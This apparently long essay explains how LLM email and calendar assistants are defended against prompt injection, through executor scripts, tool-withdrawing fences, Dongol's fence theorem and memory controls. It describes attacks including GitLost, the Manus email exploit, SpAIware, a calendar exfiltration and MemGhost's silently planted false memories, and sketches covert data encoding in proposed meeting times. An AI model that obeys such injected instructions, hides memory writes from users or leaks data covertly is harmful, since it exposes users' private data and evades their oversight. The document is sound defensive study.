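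Suppose Alice has twelve open tasks that concern the supplier, and wants the assistant to update one of them after each call. The model receives the transcript and a numbered list of the tasks. It has to answer with a *record*, a short piece of structured text with named fields, which here are an action and a task number. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, note that software can force a model to keep to such a format while it writes, and that commercial providers offer this. Otherwise the program can ask the model again whenever a record doesn't fit. The script then does the following:

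```
record = parse(model_output)
require: record has exactly the fields "action" and "task"
require: record.action is one of
         mark_done, postpone_one_week, raise_priority,
         lower_priority, flag_for_alice
require: record.task is in open_tasks(alice)
save the task's present state
perform record.action on record.task
```

If the record fails a requirement, the script stops and changes nothing. It rejects extra fields because another part of the program might act on them. The list of actions is in the code, and the list of open tasks comes from Alice's task database, which the supplier can't write to. If the script instead checked the record against the transcript, the supplier could pass the check by saying the right words on the call.

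Nylas, a company that sells software for connecting programs to mailboxes, publishes an example that sorts unread mail in much the same way. The model may answer only with one of four labels, and the code handles each label in a fixed way, such as by archiving a newsletter. If the model invents a fifth label, as models occasionally do, the code treats the message as information that needs no action and leaves it where it is.

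Because the script contains no language model, the same record always has the same effect on the same task, and a programmer can test every case in advance. The script is predictable, but it isn't safe, because it can check only whether a record is permitted, not whether it's true. Suppose one of Alice's tasks is to query the supplier's surcharge, and something said on the call leads the model to write `mark_done` for it. The record has the right fields, the action is on the list and the task exists, so the script closes the task even though the two sides haven't settled the surcharge.

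### The action-selector pattern

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the strictest form of this design, which they call the *action-selector pattern*. The model reads the user's request and chooses from a list of predefined actions, but never sees what those actions return. They compare the model to a "switch" statement, code that runs one of several branches depending on a value. Their example is a shop's chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct them to the page for changing a password. An action may also have gaps for the model to fill, such as a few values in a database query that a programmer has otherwise written.

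An outsider's text can't influence the choice of command because the model never reads it. The guarantee is as strong as with text-only output, even though the assistant can act. However, the assistant can't use anything it fetches. In a case study of an assistant that organises files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find that most of the work moves into designing the commands, and that the assistant mostly loses the ability to search by meaning, which was the reason for using a language model. Alice could ask for this morning's transcript in her own words and get it, but the assistant couldn't find out from it that the supplier wants a forecast by Friday.

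When an executor script works on transcripts, the model reads everything and is no longer immune to instructions hidden in the text, so the protection comes from restricting what it can return. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes that a model that has read untrusted text may pass whole numbers and true-or-false values, but not free text, to the part of the system that chooses actions, because a true-or-false value can't contain an instruction.

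The attacker can still make the value wrong. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that collects a month's invoices for the accounts department. A separate run of the model looks at each file and answers only whether it contains an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by sending a real one. The malicious file also can't affect the answer for any other file. Similarly, with Alice's script, the supplier can get a task postponed through a prompt injection, but could probably also get it postponed by asking for another week. Closing the task about the surcharge is worse, because Alice wouldn't have agreed to that.

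### Counting what an attacker can choose

With text-only output, the actions *A* depended only on Alice's request *r*. With an executor script, they also depend on *z*, the record that passed the checks, so *A* = *f*(*r*, *z*). The transcript can affect *A* only through *z*, which must belong to a set *Z* of acceptable records, and programmers can count the records in *Z*.

The numbers for Alice's script are invented to illustrate the calculation. With five actions and twelve tasks, the script accepts 5 × 12 = 60 different records. A *bit* is a choice between two possibilities, and *n* bits are a choice among 2ⁿ, so a choice among 60 records is log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. The script can also reject the record and change nothing, which makes 61 possible outcomes, still about 5.9 bits.

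*Measuring channel capacity to distinguish undue influence* (Newsome, McCamant and Song, 2009) develops ways to calculate this kind of figure for ordinary programs. A program's channel capacity measures how much control its inputs have over its outputs. Newsome and colleagues consider it well suited to security because it measures the worst case, and an adversary may have chosen the inputs. For Alice, 5.9 bits is an upper limit, which holds even if the supplier can find words that lead the model to any of the 60 records.

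The script accepts one record after each call. If it accepted three, whoever supplied the untrusted text could choose among up to 60³ = 216,000 sequences of records, or 17.7 bits. A second call would give them the same choice again.

A small number of outcomes can still include a terrible one. A script that could only accept the supplier's new price or do nothing would give the supplier just one bit of influence, but that bit might harm Alice's company more than any rearrangement of her tasks. If *h*(*z*) is the harm that follows from record *z*, the most harm an attacker can do is the largest value of *h*(*z*) in *Z*, however many other records there are. A small *Z* does let people inspect every record. Somebody at Alice's company can consider what would happen if the supplier picked each of the 60 records, and remove any action the company couldn't accept. They would probably replace `mark_done`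 with an action that only suggests closing the task.

### What a free-text field reopens

Alice finds the updates terse and asks for a note that explains each one. The programmer adds a third field for it, which can hold 200 characters from an alphabet of 64. Each character can carry six bits, so the note can carry up to 200 × 6 = 1,200 bits. The number of acceptable records now has more than 360 digits, so nobody can inspect them all.

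1,200 bits is a sentence or two. If the model can also read Alice's inbox and the supplier can see the task, one sentence is enough to reveal the competing quotation. The note can also contain a false reason for closing a task, a web address that the task program turns into a link, or an instruction for another agent that reads the task list later. The checks on the other two fields still work, but they don't restrict the note.

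GitHub, a site where software developers store and discuss their code, runs an executor script on a large scale. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes its Agentic Workflows, automated jobs in which an agent might correct documentation or reply to bug reports. The designers assume that the agent will try to do things it shouldn't. The agent can read from GitHub but can only queue its changes. After the agent finishes, separate code discards any kind of change the workflow's author hasn't allowed and limits the number, for example to three proposed code changes in a run. It also removes unwanted content such as web addresses and passwords. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) also restricts where changes can go. By default, the code directs a comment to the discussion that started the job, and the agent can choose another discussion only if the workflow's author has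 explicitly allowed it.

In July 2026, researchers at Noma Labs disclosed an attack on these workflows called GitLost. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), an outsider needed only to post one issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, in a public project. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) explains that the workflow read the issue and replied with a comment, and could also read the organisation's other projects, including private ones. An instruction hidden in the issue made the agent include private data in its public reply.

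The workflow was supposed to post comments, and limiting their number and destination doesn't help much if a single permitted comment is public and can contain almost anything. A workflow that could read only the public project would have had nothing private to publish. One that could only attach a label from a fixed list could have revealed just a few bits of information at a time. GitHub acknowledges in its specification that an agent working within the limits may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content", and recommends monitoring and periodic review.

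Shorter fields help somewhat. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest limiting function names to 30 characters when a coding agent needs them from untrusted documentation. With the same 64-character alphabet, each name can still carry 180 bits. They say an injection is unlikely to survive such strict formatting, a weaker claim than they make for true-or-false values.

Designers can often do without free text. For the supplier's request, the model could return the kind of task, a document chosen from a list, and a date, and the script would write "Send volume forecast by Friday" from a template. Or the model could return the number of a sentence in the transcript, and the script would copy that sentence into the task. This prevents most of the leak, because in a transcript of 600 sentences the choice conveys only about 9.2 bits, and the note can't directly quote anything from Alice's inbox.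 The note still isn't trustworthy, because the supplier spoke some of those sentences and so can write part of Alice's task list.

### Checking who can receive mail

A field for an email address needs different rules, because the harm depends on who owns the address. The script can require that the recipient be a known contact or already part of the conversation. It's safer still if the model returns the number of an entry in Alice's address book instead of the address itself. Identifying recipients by name alone is risky even when nobody is attacking. A summary of a talk by Nicolas Lidzborski of Google, *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), mentions an agent that sends sensitive data to the wrong person because two names are similar.

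Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a more elaborate rule. Proton Bridge MCP is a third-party server that connects an AI assistant to a mailbox at Proton, an encrypted mail service. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. The server records where it has found each address. The assistant may write to an address that has appeared in the sender, recipient, copy or reply-to line of a message. If the server has found an address only in the text of a message or in an attachment, it blocks mail to that address, and no argument in the tool call can override the block. Users can permit further addresses in a configuration file that the assistant can't access.

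This rule defeats the attack in Considus' example, an email that asks the assistant to forward all invoices to an address given in the text. However, whoever sends an email also writes its headers. If the attacker sends the message from that address or copies that address on it, the address will appear in the headers, which makes it acceptable to the server. The rule is good at stopping mail to addresses that haven't appeared in headers, but much weaker against someone who corresponds with the user.

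A stricter script could accept only people to whom Alice has written before. It would have to identify them from messages she wrote herself, because some mail programs add contacts automatically, and counting the assistant's messages would let the assistant extend the list. A meeting's guest list is also unreliable if the supplier sent the invitation, since the supplier could have added any address. Alice would have to write the first message to anyone new, which seems a minor inconvenience for most people, though not for a salesperson.

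Even a perfect list of recipients can't protect Alice from the supplier, who belongs on it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that allowing every address inside a company without further checks would prevent leaks to outsiders, but the assistant could still ask a colleague to approve something dangerous. Mail to legitimate recipients therefore needs limits on its content too. For a follow-up, the script could fill a template with a date and the name of a document, and attach only files that the supplier has already seen.

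The address in the "From" field also needs to be restricted. The Proton server initially permits only the user's own address and the address that owns the user's aliases (alternative addresses that hide the main one). An injected instruction therefore can't make a message appear to come from the user's accountant.

### Drafts, reversible actions and limits

A script can save a message as a draft and let Alice decide whether to send it. Nylas' example does this with replies to urgent mail. The code takes the recipient and subject from the original message, and the model writes the body. The model drafts each reply from that email alone, so a malicious message can produce a foolish draft but can't fill it with other people's correspondence. If the model had searched the whole inbox for background, the draft could contain private data that Alice might not notice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues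 warn that an attacker could encode data in invisible characters. A script can remove those characters, but it can't tell whether an ordinary-looking sentence reveals something confidential.

The Proton server has a separate mode in which the assistant can file, label and draft mail but has none of the five tools that send it. Considus prefers this to refusing each attempt to send, arguing that someone can talk a model out of a refusal. That is true only when the model itself does the refusing. A refusal by the server's code is as firm as a missing tool if the programmer got the rule right, but removing the tools avoids the risk of a faulty rule.

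Within Alice's own systems, the script can use actions she can undo where possible. It can archive a message instead of deleting it, and save a task's old date before postponing it. A new calendar entry is reversible only until invitations go out, because deleting the entry doesn't remove them from the guests' inboxes. Alice also has to notice a change in time to undo it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list hiding an urgent email in a folder the user is unlikely to check as one of an attacker's goals, and an archive is such a folder. The script can make this harder by sending one daily notice, worded by a programmer, that lists everything it has archived.

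Rate limits restrict how much damage an attacker can do before somebody notices. They work well against spam and attacks that need many steps, but hardly at all against an attack that needs only one email. They should cover the whole account, because if each incoming message had its own allowance, an attacker could increase the total by sending more messages.

All these rules work only if the script alone holds the *credentials*, the passwords or digital keys that let a program send mail or change a calendar. If the agent has a copy, it can bypass the script and contact the mail service directly. GitHub keeps the agent in an isolated environment without any secrets. Only the later job that processes the queued changes has permission to write. Under GitHub's specification, a job that creates issues, for example, shouldn't also have permission to change code, so that a mistake in one script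 exposes less.

The Proton server's sending tools run only if the call contains `confirmed=true`, which the assistant should add only after showing the user the recipient, subject and text. This check is weaker than it looks, and Considus calls it a speed bump, because an assistant under an attacker's influence could add `confirmed=true` without the user's approval. Confirmation is reliable only if it reaches the script from Alice by a route the model can't use.

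### GREMLIN

The scheduling assistant GREMLIN, which a developer built for personal use, combines most of these rules. *Building an AI Scheduling Assistant That Can't Go Rogue...I Hope*, the developer's account, explains why it needed them. GREMLIN could already read the developer's mail, but to arrange meetings it also had to send mail, and the developer didn't want an assistant that could email passwords to strangers.

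GREMLIN reads a request for a meeting, checks the calendar and picks some times. It then sends a record to a gateway, a small program on a separate server that has access to the developer's mail account. The gateway contains the email templates, and GREMLIN supplies only the recipient's name and address, the type of meeting (one of six) and the proposed times. A meeting must last between 15 and 120 minutes, and GREMLIN can propose up to five times within the next 14 days. The gateway rejects unexpected fields and sends at most 20 emails a day. It copies in the people on the original email, as "reply all" would. The developer must press a button in the messaging program Slack before the gateway sends anything or creates a calendar entry, and requests expire after 72 hours.

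The developer compares this to the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection. As with those queries, nothing GREMLIN puts in a gap can turn the scheduling email into another kind of action. But neither a parameterised query nor this gateway checks whether a value is correct, so GREMLIN can still supply the wrong address. The recipient's name is also a text field, so it could hold a sentence instead of a name unless the gateway restricts its length and characters.

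The proposed times can carry data too. If meetings could start at any of 16 times on each of ten working days, there would be 160 possible starting times and about 820 million ways to choose five of them, enough to encode 29.6 bits. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or just under 20 bits. An attacker who could get GREMLIN to encode a login code from the developer's inbox in the proposed times might therefore receive it in a polite email about a meeting. The developer would see five ordinary times in Slack and have little reason to reject them. The attack would be awkward, and nobody has reported one like it, but the gateway could prevent it by choosing the first few free times from the calendar instead of letting GREMLIN choose. GREMLIN would then need to return only the length and type of the meeting.

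GREMLIN also writes a short note explaining each proposal. The note appears in Slack but never in the email, and the developer finds it useful for understanding GREMLIN's decisions. Keeping the notes out of the email removes one way for data to leak, but a note can still contain an attacker's false reason for approving the request.

The developer used the model Claude to help build the system in a single session and to review its security. The account reports no attempts to attack the system, which the developer calls probably airtight. The rules are sound enough in principle, but there is no independent evidence that the code enforces them correctly.

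### Code that the model writes after reading

Some assistants can write a program and run it, which is useful for calculations and unfamiliar file formats. From a distance this resembles an executor script, since in both cases ordinary code carries out the model's output. But a programmer wrote Alice's script before the supplier said anything, while an assistant of this kind may write its program after reading the supplier's words. The untrusted text can then influence the instructions themselves, and the program can do whatever its surroundings permit. (A program that the model writes from Alice's request alone, before reading anything else, doesn't have this weakness.)

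TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that in 2026 the security research group Salt Labs found a flaw in Manus, an AI agent that users can connect to Gmail. When the researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction, Manus identified it as malicious and warned the user. They noticed, however, that Manus had started to follow the instruction and had stopped only because a safety mechanism intervened. They then disguised a small, harmless piece of code in another email. Manus decoded the text, apparently to display it, and in doing so ran the code on its server. The warning appeared only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

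A warning before the code ran would have stopped this test, but Manus would still have had to recognise every disguise. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend running generated code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with only the files and connections it needs. This limits damage to other systems, but the data the program must process may still leak through its results. In Alice's case, the same disguised text could at most make the model choose the wrong record out of 60, because the script has no instruction to run anything it finds in a transcript.

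## Withdrawing tools once untrusted text has been read

A *fence* restricts an assistant only after it has read untrusted text, whereas an executor script restricts it all the time, even when Alice's request involves nobody else's words. The assistant starts with all its tools. When it reads an outsider's words, code outside the model withdraws the tools that could do harm, and nothing the model writes can restore them. For example, Alice's assistant could email her manager before opening the transcript of the supplier's call, but afterwards any request to send mail would fail.

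### The combination to break

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises users never to combine private data, untrusted content and external communication. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft. A mail assistant can hardly work without the first two, so the tools to withdraw are usually those that send information out.

Willison lists more than a dozen products from which researchers extracted data, including Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and ChatGPT. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. He worries more about people who connect tools from different makers, because no vendor is responsible for the combination. Even one connection can be enough to expose private data. GitHub's own MCP server, for example, could read public issues, access private projects and publish proposed changes to code.

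Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. A new session starts with an empty *context*, the text the model receives on each turn. If a task needs all three abilities in the same session, Meta says a person should supervise, for instance by approving actions.

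Meta's example, Email-Bot, does much the same work as Alice's assistant. It could satisfy the rule by reading mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, or by having a person check new mail before it goes to anyone but a trusted recipient. Both options have gaps, because a friend's email may quote a stranger and Alice's supplier is a trusted recipient.

The third property is broader than the trifecta's, because it includes changes that send nothing out. Willison welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers*, since the trifecta covers only stolen data and prompt injection can do worse. Posting as simonw, he then objected that Meta's diagram marks untrusted input plus the ability to change state as safe if the agent has no private data. He thinks that pair can do harm by itself. Alice's assistant, for example, wouldn't need any private data to accept the supplier's price in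 her name. Meta could answer that her mail account is a sensitive system, so the assistant has all three properties. But almost anything worth changing is sensitive in that sense, so the rule would then come close to forbidding any change after reading untrusted text.

Meta lets an agent swap one property for another during a session, as long as it can't switch back. In its example, an agent first uses the internet without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. Meta doesn't detail how to build this switch safely. If the switch disables only communication, an instruction the agent picked up on the internet could still make it damage the internal systems.

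### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT users can choose to restrict its tools by turning on Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents as an optional setting for users at higher risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) dates the announcement to 13 February. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, explains that the setting limits outbound network requests to make data theft through prompt injection less likely, and that some useful features, including web browsing, stop working or work less well.

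Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* describes the setting as "deterministically disabling" certain tools, so their protection doesn't depend on whether the model recognises an attack. Because the tools are off from the start, the software doesn't have to work out which text is untrusted. This removes one source of mistakes, but the user also loses the tools in conversations that contain no untrusted text.

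### Relative security

Proving that a restriction on the assistant works requires a definition of success. *Noninterference*, the requirement that nothing an outsider receives depends on Alice's private data, is too strict for an assistant that is supposed to tell people when she is free. Counting every obeyed injection as a failure is also a poor measure of leaks, because a stranger who tricks the assistant into sending Alice's calendar may get only what he would have got by asking for a meeting.

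*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the agent with an imaginary *reference agent*. Both agents follow the same plan and work under the same *monitor*. The plan is a program of steps fixed from Alice's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. The monitor is ordinary code that allows or refuses each tool call and each reading of untrusted text. The agents differ only in that the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to tell two values of Alice's data apart, some message would also let him tell them apart through the reference agent.

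Let *s* be Alice's private data and *x* the message the attacker sends. Let *O*(*s*, *x*) be what the attacker observes of the real agent, and *V*(*s*, *x*) what he would observe of the reference agent. Relative security requires that if *O*(*s*₁, *x*) ≠ *O*(*s*₂, *x*) for some *x*, then *V*(*s*₁, *x*′) ≠ *V*(*s*₂, *x*′) for some *x*′, which may differ from *x*.

Dongol explains this with two small agents. In Meeting Reply, Alice has authorised her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker instead writes an instruction to send the calendar, and the model obeys. Alice never authorised that, but the reference agent would have sent the same calendar in reply to a genuine request, so Meeting Reply is relatively secure. In Reset Code, the assistant also has access to a password reset code, and the attacker tells it to include the code. No email could make the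 reference agent send the code, so Reset Code isn't relatively secure.

Unlike older definitions, this one doesn't require a list of what the agent may disclose for each task, because the plan already determines it. Dongol also proves that if the reference agent's disclosure stays within a given limit, a relatively secure agent's does too. A designer can therefore check the plan alone for excessive disclosure, without considering injections.

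But the definition can be too permissive, because *x*′ may be different for each pair of secrets. Suppose the plan lets anyone ask whether Alice is free at a given hour, and an injection makes the agent send the free and busy hours of her whole week. Any two different weeks differ in at least one hour, and the reference agent would reveal that difference to someone who asked about that hour. The agent therefore counts as relatively secure, even though the attacker gets forty answers instead of one. Dongol makes the same point with a secret that the attacker may guess once. The agent that leaks the whole week fails Dongol's stricter version of the definition, in which *x*′ may depend on *x* but not on the secrets.

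### The fence theorem

In Dongol's Leaky Summariser, the agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. It can also open web pages. The email contains an instruction to open a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the address, and the model follows it. The plan never opens a page, so the reference agent reveals nothing. The real agent reveals the account number, so it isn't relatively secure. It would be relatively secure with only the inbox or only the web tool, because the leak requires both, as the trifecta predicts.

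A fence repairs it. The monitor keeps a set *C* of tools that the agent may use at the moment, and a fixed set *F* of tools to withdraw:

```
C = all tools the agent starts with
on a request for tool t:
    allow it if t is in C, otherwise refuse silently
when untrusted text is read:
    remove every tool in F from C
```

With the web tool in *F*, the arrival of the email removes it, and the injected request fails. Dongol's *fence theorem* generalises this to every plan, under four conditions:

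- *F* contains every tool that an injected instruction can call.
- The monitor never gives a tool in *F* back.
- Each injection is a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so the moment when it obeys can't depend on Alice's secrets or on the monitor's answers.

Otherwise, the theorem holds however gullible the model is. The model may treat any sentence as an instruction and fill in a call's arguments from anything in its memory, including secrets. The theorem applies to runs that end. For runs that may go on forever, Dongol adds the condition that the model can't keep obeying injections without ever returning to the plan.

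The proof compares the two agents step by step. Before the first untrusted text arrives, the real model has no injection to follow, so both agents do the same things. Afterwards, whenever the real model follows an injection, it requests a tool in *F* and the monitor refuses, with no effect that the attacker can see. The reference agent waits instead. Then both take the next step of the plan, and the monitor gives both the same answer. The attacker receives the same messages in the same order from either agent, though perhaps at different times. Because the same *x* works for both agents, the fence also satisfies the stricter definition.

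Dongol checked the results using about 31,600 lines of code for Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. The AI tool Claude Code helped write the theorems and proofs. Isabelle checked every proof but can't check whether the definitions describe real agents accurately, so a mistake is more likely there.

The first condition is hard to meet because a designer can't know which tools a stranger's sentence might lead the model to call. The cautious choice is to put every tool that could harm Alice into *F*. The third condition excludes injections that make the agent carry out several steps. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the email's text back to its author. The fence withdraws web access but has to leave the mail tool, because the plan needs it. The injected steps overwrite the stored text of the email with the secret, so the planned reply sends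 the secret to the email's author. To prevent this, the software has to discard whatever the injected steps write, and the fence has to cover reading as well as sending. Reading can also leak information, since an attacker who runs two web pages can learn one bit from which of them the agent opens.

A model that reacts to what it finds violates the fourth condition. Ordinary agents react this way constantly, for instance when they try another approach after a call fails. Dongol leaves such models to future work.

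The theorem also assumes that the monitor handles every tool call and every reading of untrusted text, and that the attacker can't see what happens when the agent shows Alice a reply. EchoLeak would have broken the second assumption, because displaying the reply loaded a picture, which sent the data to the attacker.

### When the fence goes up

Dongol lets some plans include a step, called a lock, that withdraws the mail tool for the rest of the run. Whether the agent is secure depends on where the lock comes in the plan.

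The late fence locks after the model has read both the attacker's email and a secret, so the model briefly holds the instruction and the secret while it can still send mail. The middle fence locks after the email but before the secret, which stops the model from sending that secret. But an agent may start with private data in memory, perhaps from earlier work, and the model can send that data after it reads the email and before the fence locks. Only the early fence, which locks before the first untrusted text arrives, prevents the model from sending anything after it reads the attacker's instruction.

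Dongol borrowed the concept of relative security from research on processors that guess which instructions come next and run them early, a behavior attackers have used to extract secrets. In that setting, the code that would leak secrets is already in the program, so a programmer can put a barrier just before it. With a prompt injection, the untrusted text supplies the leaking tool call, and the model may make that call at any time after reading the text, so the barrier has to come before the model reads it.

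Alice's assistant is safest if the monitor withdraws the tools as part of opening the transcript, without waiting for a request from the model. The model then never has access to the supplier's words and the mail tool at the same time.

A designer might prefer to allow some calls after the assistant has read mail, such as opening one harmless newsletter page. Dongol shows how this can leak secret data. An attacker can inject an instruction to open the newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and a forbidden page if it is 1. The monitor allows the first call and blocks the second, so an attacker who can see whether a request went out learns the bit.

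### Budgets

A budget limits how often the agent may use a tool. Dongol examines two agents with the same budget of one message per run, and only one of them is secure.

In Budget Race, the agent reads Alice's calendar and a reset code, then an email from the attacker. The email is a genuine meeting request, so the plan will answer it with the calendar, but it also contains an instruction to include the reset code. The model follows the instruction and sends a message containing the code before the plan's own reply is sent. That message uses up the budget of one message, so the monitor blocks the calendar reply.

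In Budget First, the agent sends the calendar before it reads the email. This uses up its message budget, so every injected attempt to send a message fails. The effect is the same as withdrawing the send tool before the agent reads the email. The budget protects only against injections that send mail, and any other tool whose use the attacker can observe would need its own protection.

Alice's assistant can seldom work in this order, because a reply can't come before the message it answers.

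### Giving the tools back

The software has to restore the withdrawn tools at some point, or the assistant would soon become useless. But the theorem's second condition rules out restoring them within a session, because the model's context still contains the untrusted text.

In Dongol's Stale Loop, an agent reads a confidential report each day, posts it to Alice's own workspace, and then reads an email. Reading the email withdraws the tools, but reading the next day's report restores them because it comes from a trusted source. The first email is still in the context, so on the second day the model follows the email's instructions and sends the new report to the attacker.

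A programmer could easily make the same mistake in a chat assistant. Suppose Alice has the call summarised in the morning, and in the afternoon she asks in the same conversation for an email to her manager. Her request is genuine, so the programmer might let it restore the mail tool. But the supplier's sentence is still in the conversation, and with the mail tool restored, the model can obey it.

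The remedy is to give the tools back only in a fresh session with an empty context. Dongol's Session Loop does this for every email and is secure. Alice then has to repeat anything from the earlier conversation that the assistant still needs. If the software instead carries over a summary of that conversation, the supplier's influence comes with it.

### What relative security doesn't cover

Dongol addresses only leaks. If the supplier gets the assistant to cancel the meeting with his rival, the agent still counts as relatively secure because nothing private reaches the supplier. The fence can prevent the cancellation if the designer puts the tool that cancels meetings into *F*, but the theorem does not cover this.

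The paper also leaves out most side channels, which leak data through accidental effects, and tools whose answer depends on the question. For example, a search engine run by the attacker receives Alice's data in the query and can tailor its reply to that data, perhaps including a new instruction. Dongol assesses user approval and origin labels separately, as later sections discuss.

The largest group excluded is agents whose model chooses each call after seeing the result of the last, as Alice's assistant does. These agents have no plan, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. A simpler argument still covers them without a theorem if *F* contains every outgoing channel, which requires a complete list of those channels. The assistant can then send data out only before it reads any untrusted text in that session, so the text can't have influenced what it sends. This is the same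 guarantee that text-only output gives, except that it begins partway through the session.

### A calendar entry as an outgoing channel

Miggo's attack shows how easily a designer could leave something off that list. An invitation made Gemini copy private meeting details into a new calendar event. Writing to the user's own calendar seems like an internal change, but the researchers could read the event and the private details in it. *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025) had already described attacks on Gemini through calendar invitations.

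The designer therefore has to ask, for each tool, who can read what it writes. A calendar entry sends nothing out if only Alice can open the calendar, but it becomes an outgoing channel if she shares the calendar or invites the supplier. Those readers may change after the designer has drawn up *F*, because Alice can later share a calendar or task list without thinking of her assistant. Code could look up the current readers before each write, but withdrawing every tool that writes to anything shareable would be simpler.

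OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, points out that when an agent reads customers' records and drafts messages, requiring approval before it sends a message doesn't stop disclosure through another path the company permits.

The attack also shows that the software should withdraw tools after the assistant reads the calendar. Dongol notes that a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders isn't a trusted source, however private it feels to its owner. Applying this rule strictly is annoying. If Alice starts the day by asking what is on her calendar, the assistant can't send mail until she begins a new session. The software could avoid this by giving the model only the start and end times of meetings, which would be enough to find a free hour but not to tell her what the meetings are about.

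### MemGhost

A fresh session protects Alice only if nothing from earlier sessions carries over into it. Many assistants have a *memory* where the model records facts and preferences, and the software loads text from it into later conversations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, examined whether a single email could plant a false memory. Their main targets included OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory in text files and loads some of them into its context every time it runs.

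An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false statement, gave no sign of this in its reply to the user, and behaved differently because of the statement in a later session that no longer contained the email. The attacker could send one email, received no feedback, and didn't know which model the victim used.

To test this, the researchers built WhisperBench, which has 108 cases with false facts and preferences about topics such as health, money and computer security. Each case has an inbox on a real mail server, with ordinary messages and one from the attacker, and a question to ask later. The researchers started with 200 candidates and kept those in which the false statement changed the agent's behaviour when they put it directly into memory. The success rates therefore apply to false memories already known to work once saved.

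Their attack, MemGhost, is a language model trained to write the emails. The researchers ran their own stand-in agent with a mailbox, files and a memory, and had a model write many candidate emails for it. Another model gave one score for what the stand-in saved and another for how well its reply concealed this. The researchers added a small constant to the second score and multiplied the two, so an email that planted nothing scored zero. They trained MemGhost on the emails that scored well, then improved it by trial and error against stand-ins with different models and instructions. They used 52 cases for training and 56 for the test, in which MemGhost wrote each email in one attempt.

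The table shows the share of test cases that met all three conditions. The agent checks the mail on a schedule in background mode and when the user asks in foreground mode.

| Model in the agent | Background | Foreground |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
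| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |

Five simpler attacks used fixed templates containing a plain request to save the statement silently. None of them ever succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so anyone who tested only those attacks would have thought both models safe. MemGhost also worked on two other agents, NanoClaw and Hermes, with success rates of 80.4% and 82.1% in the background mode, although the researchers had not trained it on either.

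MiniMax's foreground figure is low because it tended to write out its reasoning, so the user could see what had happened. It still saved the false statement in 98.2% of those cases. Asking any agent to report its actions has a similar effect, though in background mode no user is there to ask. When the user's request included such an instruction, the attack's success rate against GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false statement in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have had to notice the report and delete the entry.

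The researchers also tried a filter for incoming mail, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, and a program that audits the agent's actions. MemGhost often got past each of these defenses, none of which removed the agent's ability to write to its memory.

### Fencing the memory

If withdrawn tools return with each new session, a false memory can bypass the restriction. On Monday, the assistant reads the supplier's email and the software withdraws the mail tool, but the model still saves a note that this supplier should always receive competing offers for comparison. On Tuesday, a new session starts with all the tools available, and the monitor detects no untrusted text. The software loads the note, and when Alice next asks for a message to the supplier, the assistant attaches the competing supplier's quotation.

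Meta's rule has the same gap if a designer doesn't count the memory as state. The assistant would have two properties on Monday and a different two on Tuesday, so it would satisfy the rule in both sessions and still leak.

Dongol analyses an earlier attack of this kind, SpAIware, in which a document or web page got ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory. In every later conversation, the instruction made ChatGPT send out the user's messages in the web address of an image. A fence that withdraws tools after ChatGPT reads a web page, but not after it loads its memory, fails against this attack. The fence theorem applies if loading the memory also counts as reading untrusted text.

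Withdrawing tools this way is secure but makes the assistant less useful. If the assistant loads its memory at the start of every session, and that memory counts as untrusted text, Alice would never have a mail tool. The software could leave the memory out when she wants something sent, but then the assistant wouldn't know how she likes her letters to begin.

The other remedy is to treat the memory as an outgoing channel to later sessions, and withdraw the tool that writes to it once the assistant has read untrusted text. Dongol's model can't be used to evaluate this remedy, because in that model a saved note doesn't change what the next session loads. The reasoning seems sound if the software then blocks writes to every place from which later sessions load text they treat as trusted. OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary files, so withdrawing a tool called "remember" would achieve little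 if the model could still edit those files. With this remedy, Alice's assistant would remember only what she told it in sessions without outsiders' text. It couldn't save a customer's new address from an email, which is the sort of thing people want an assistant to remember.

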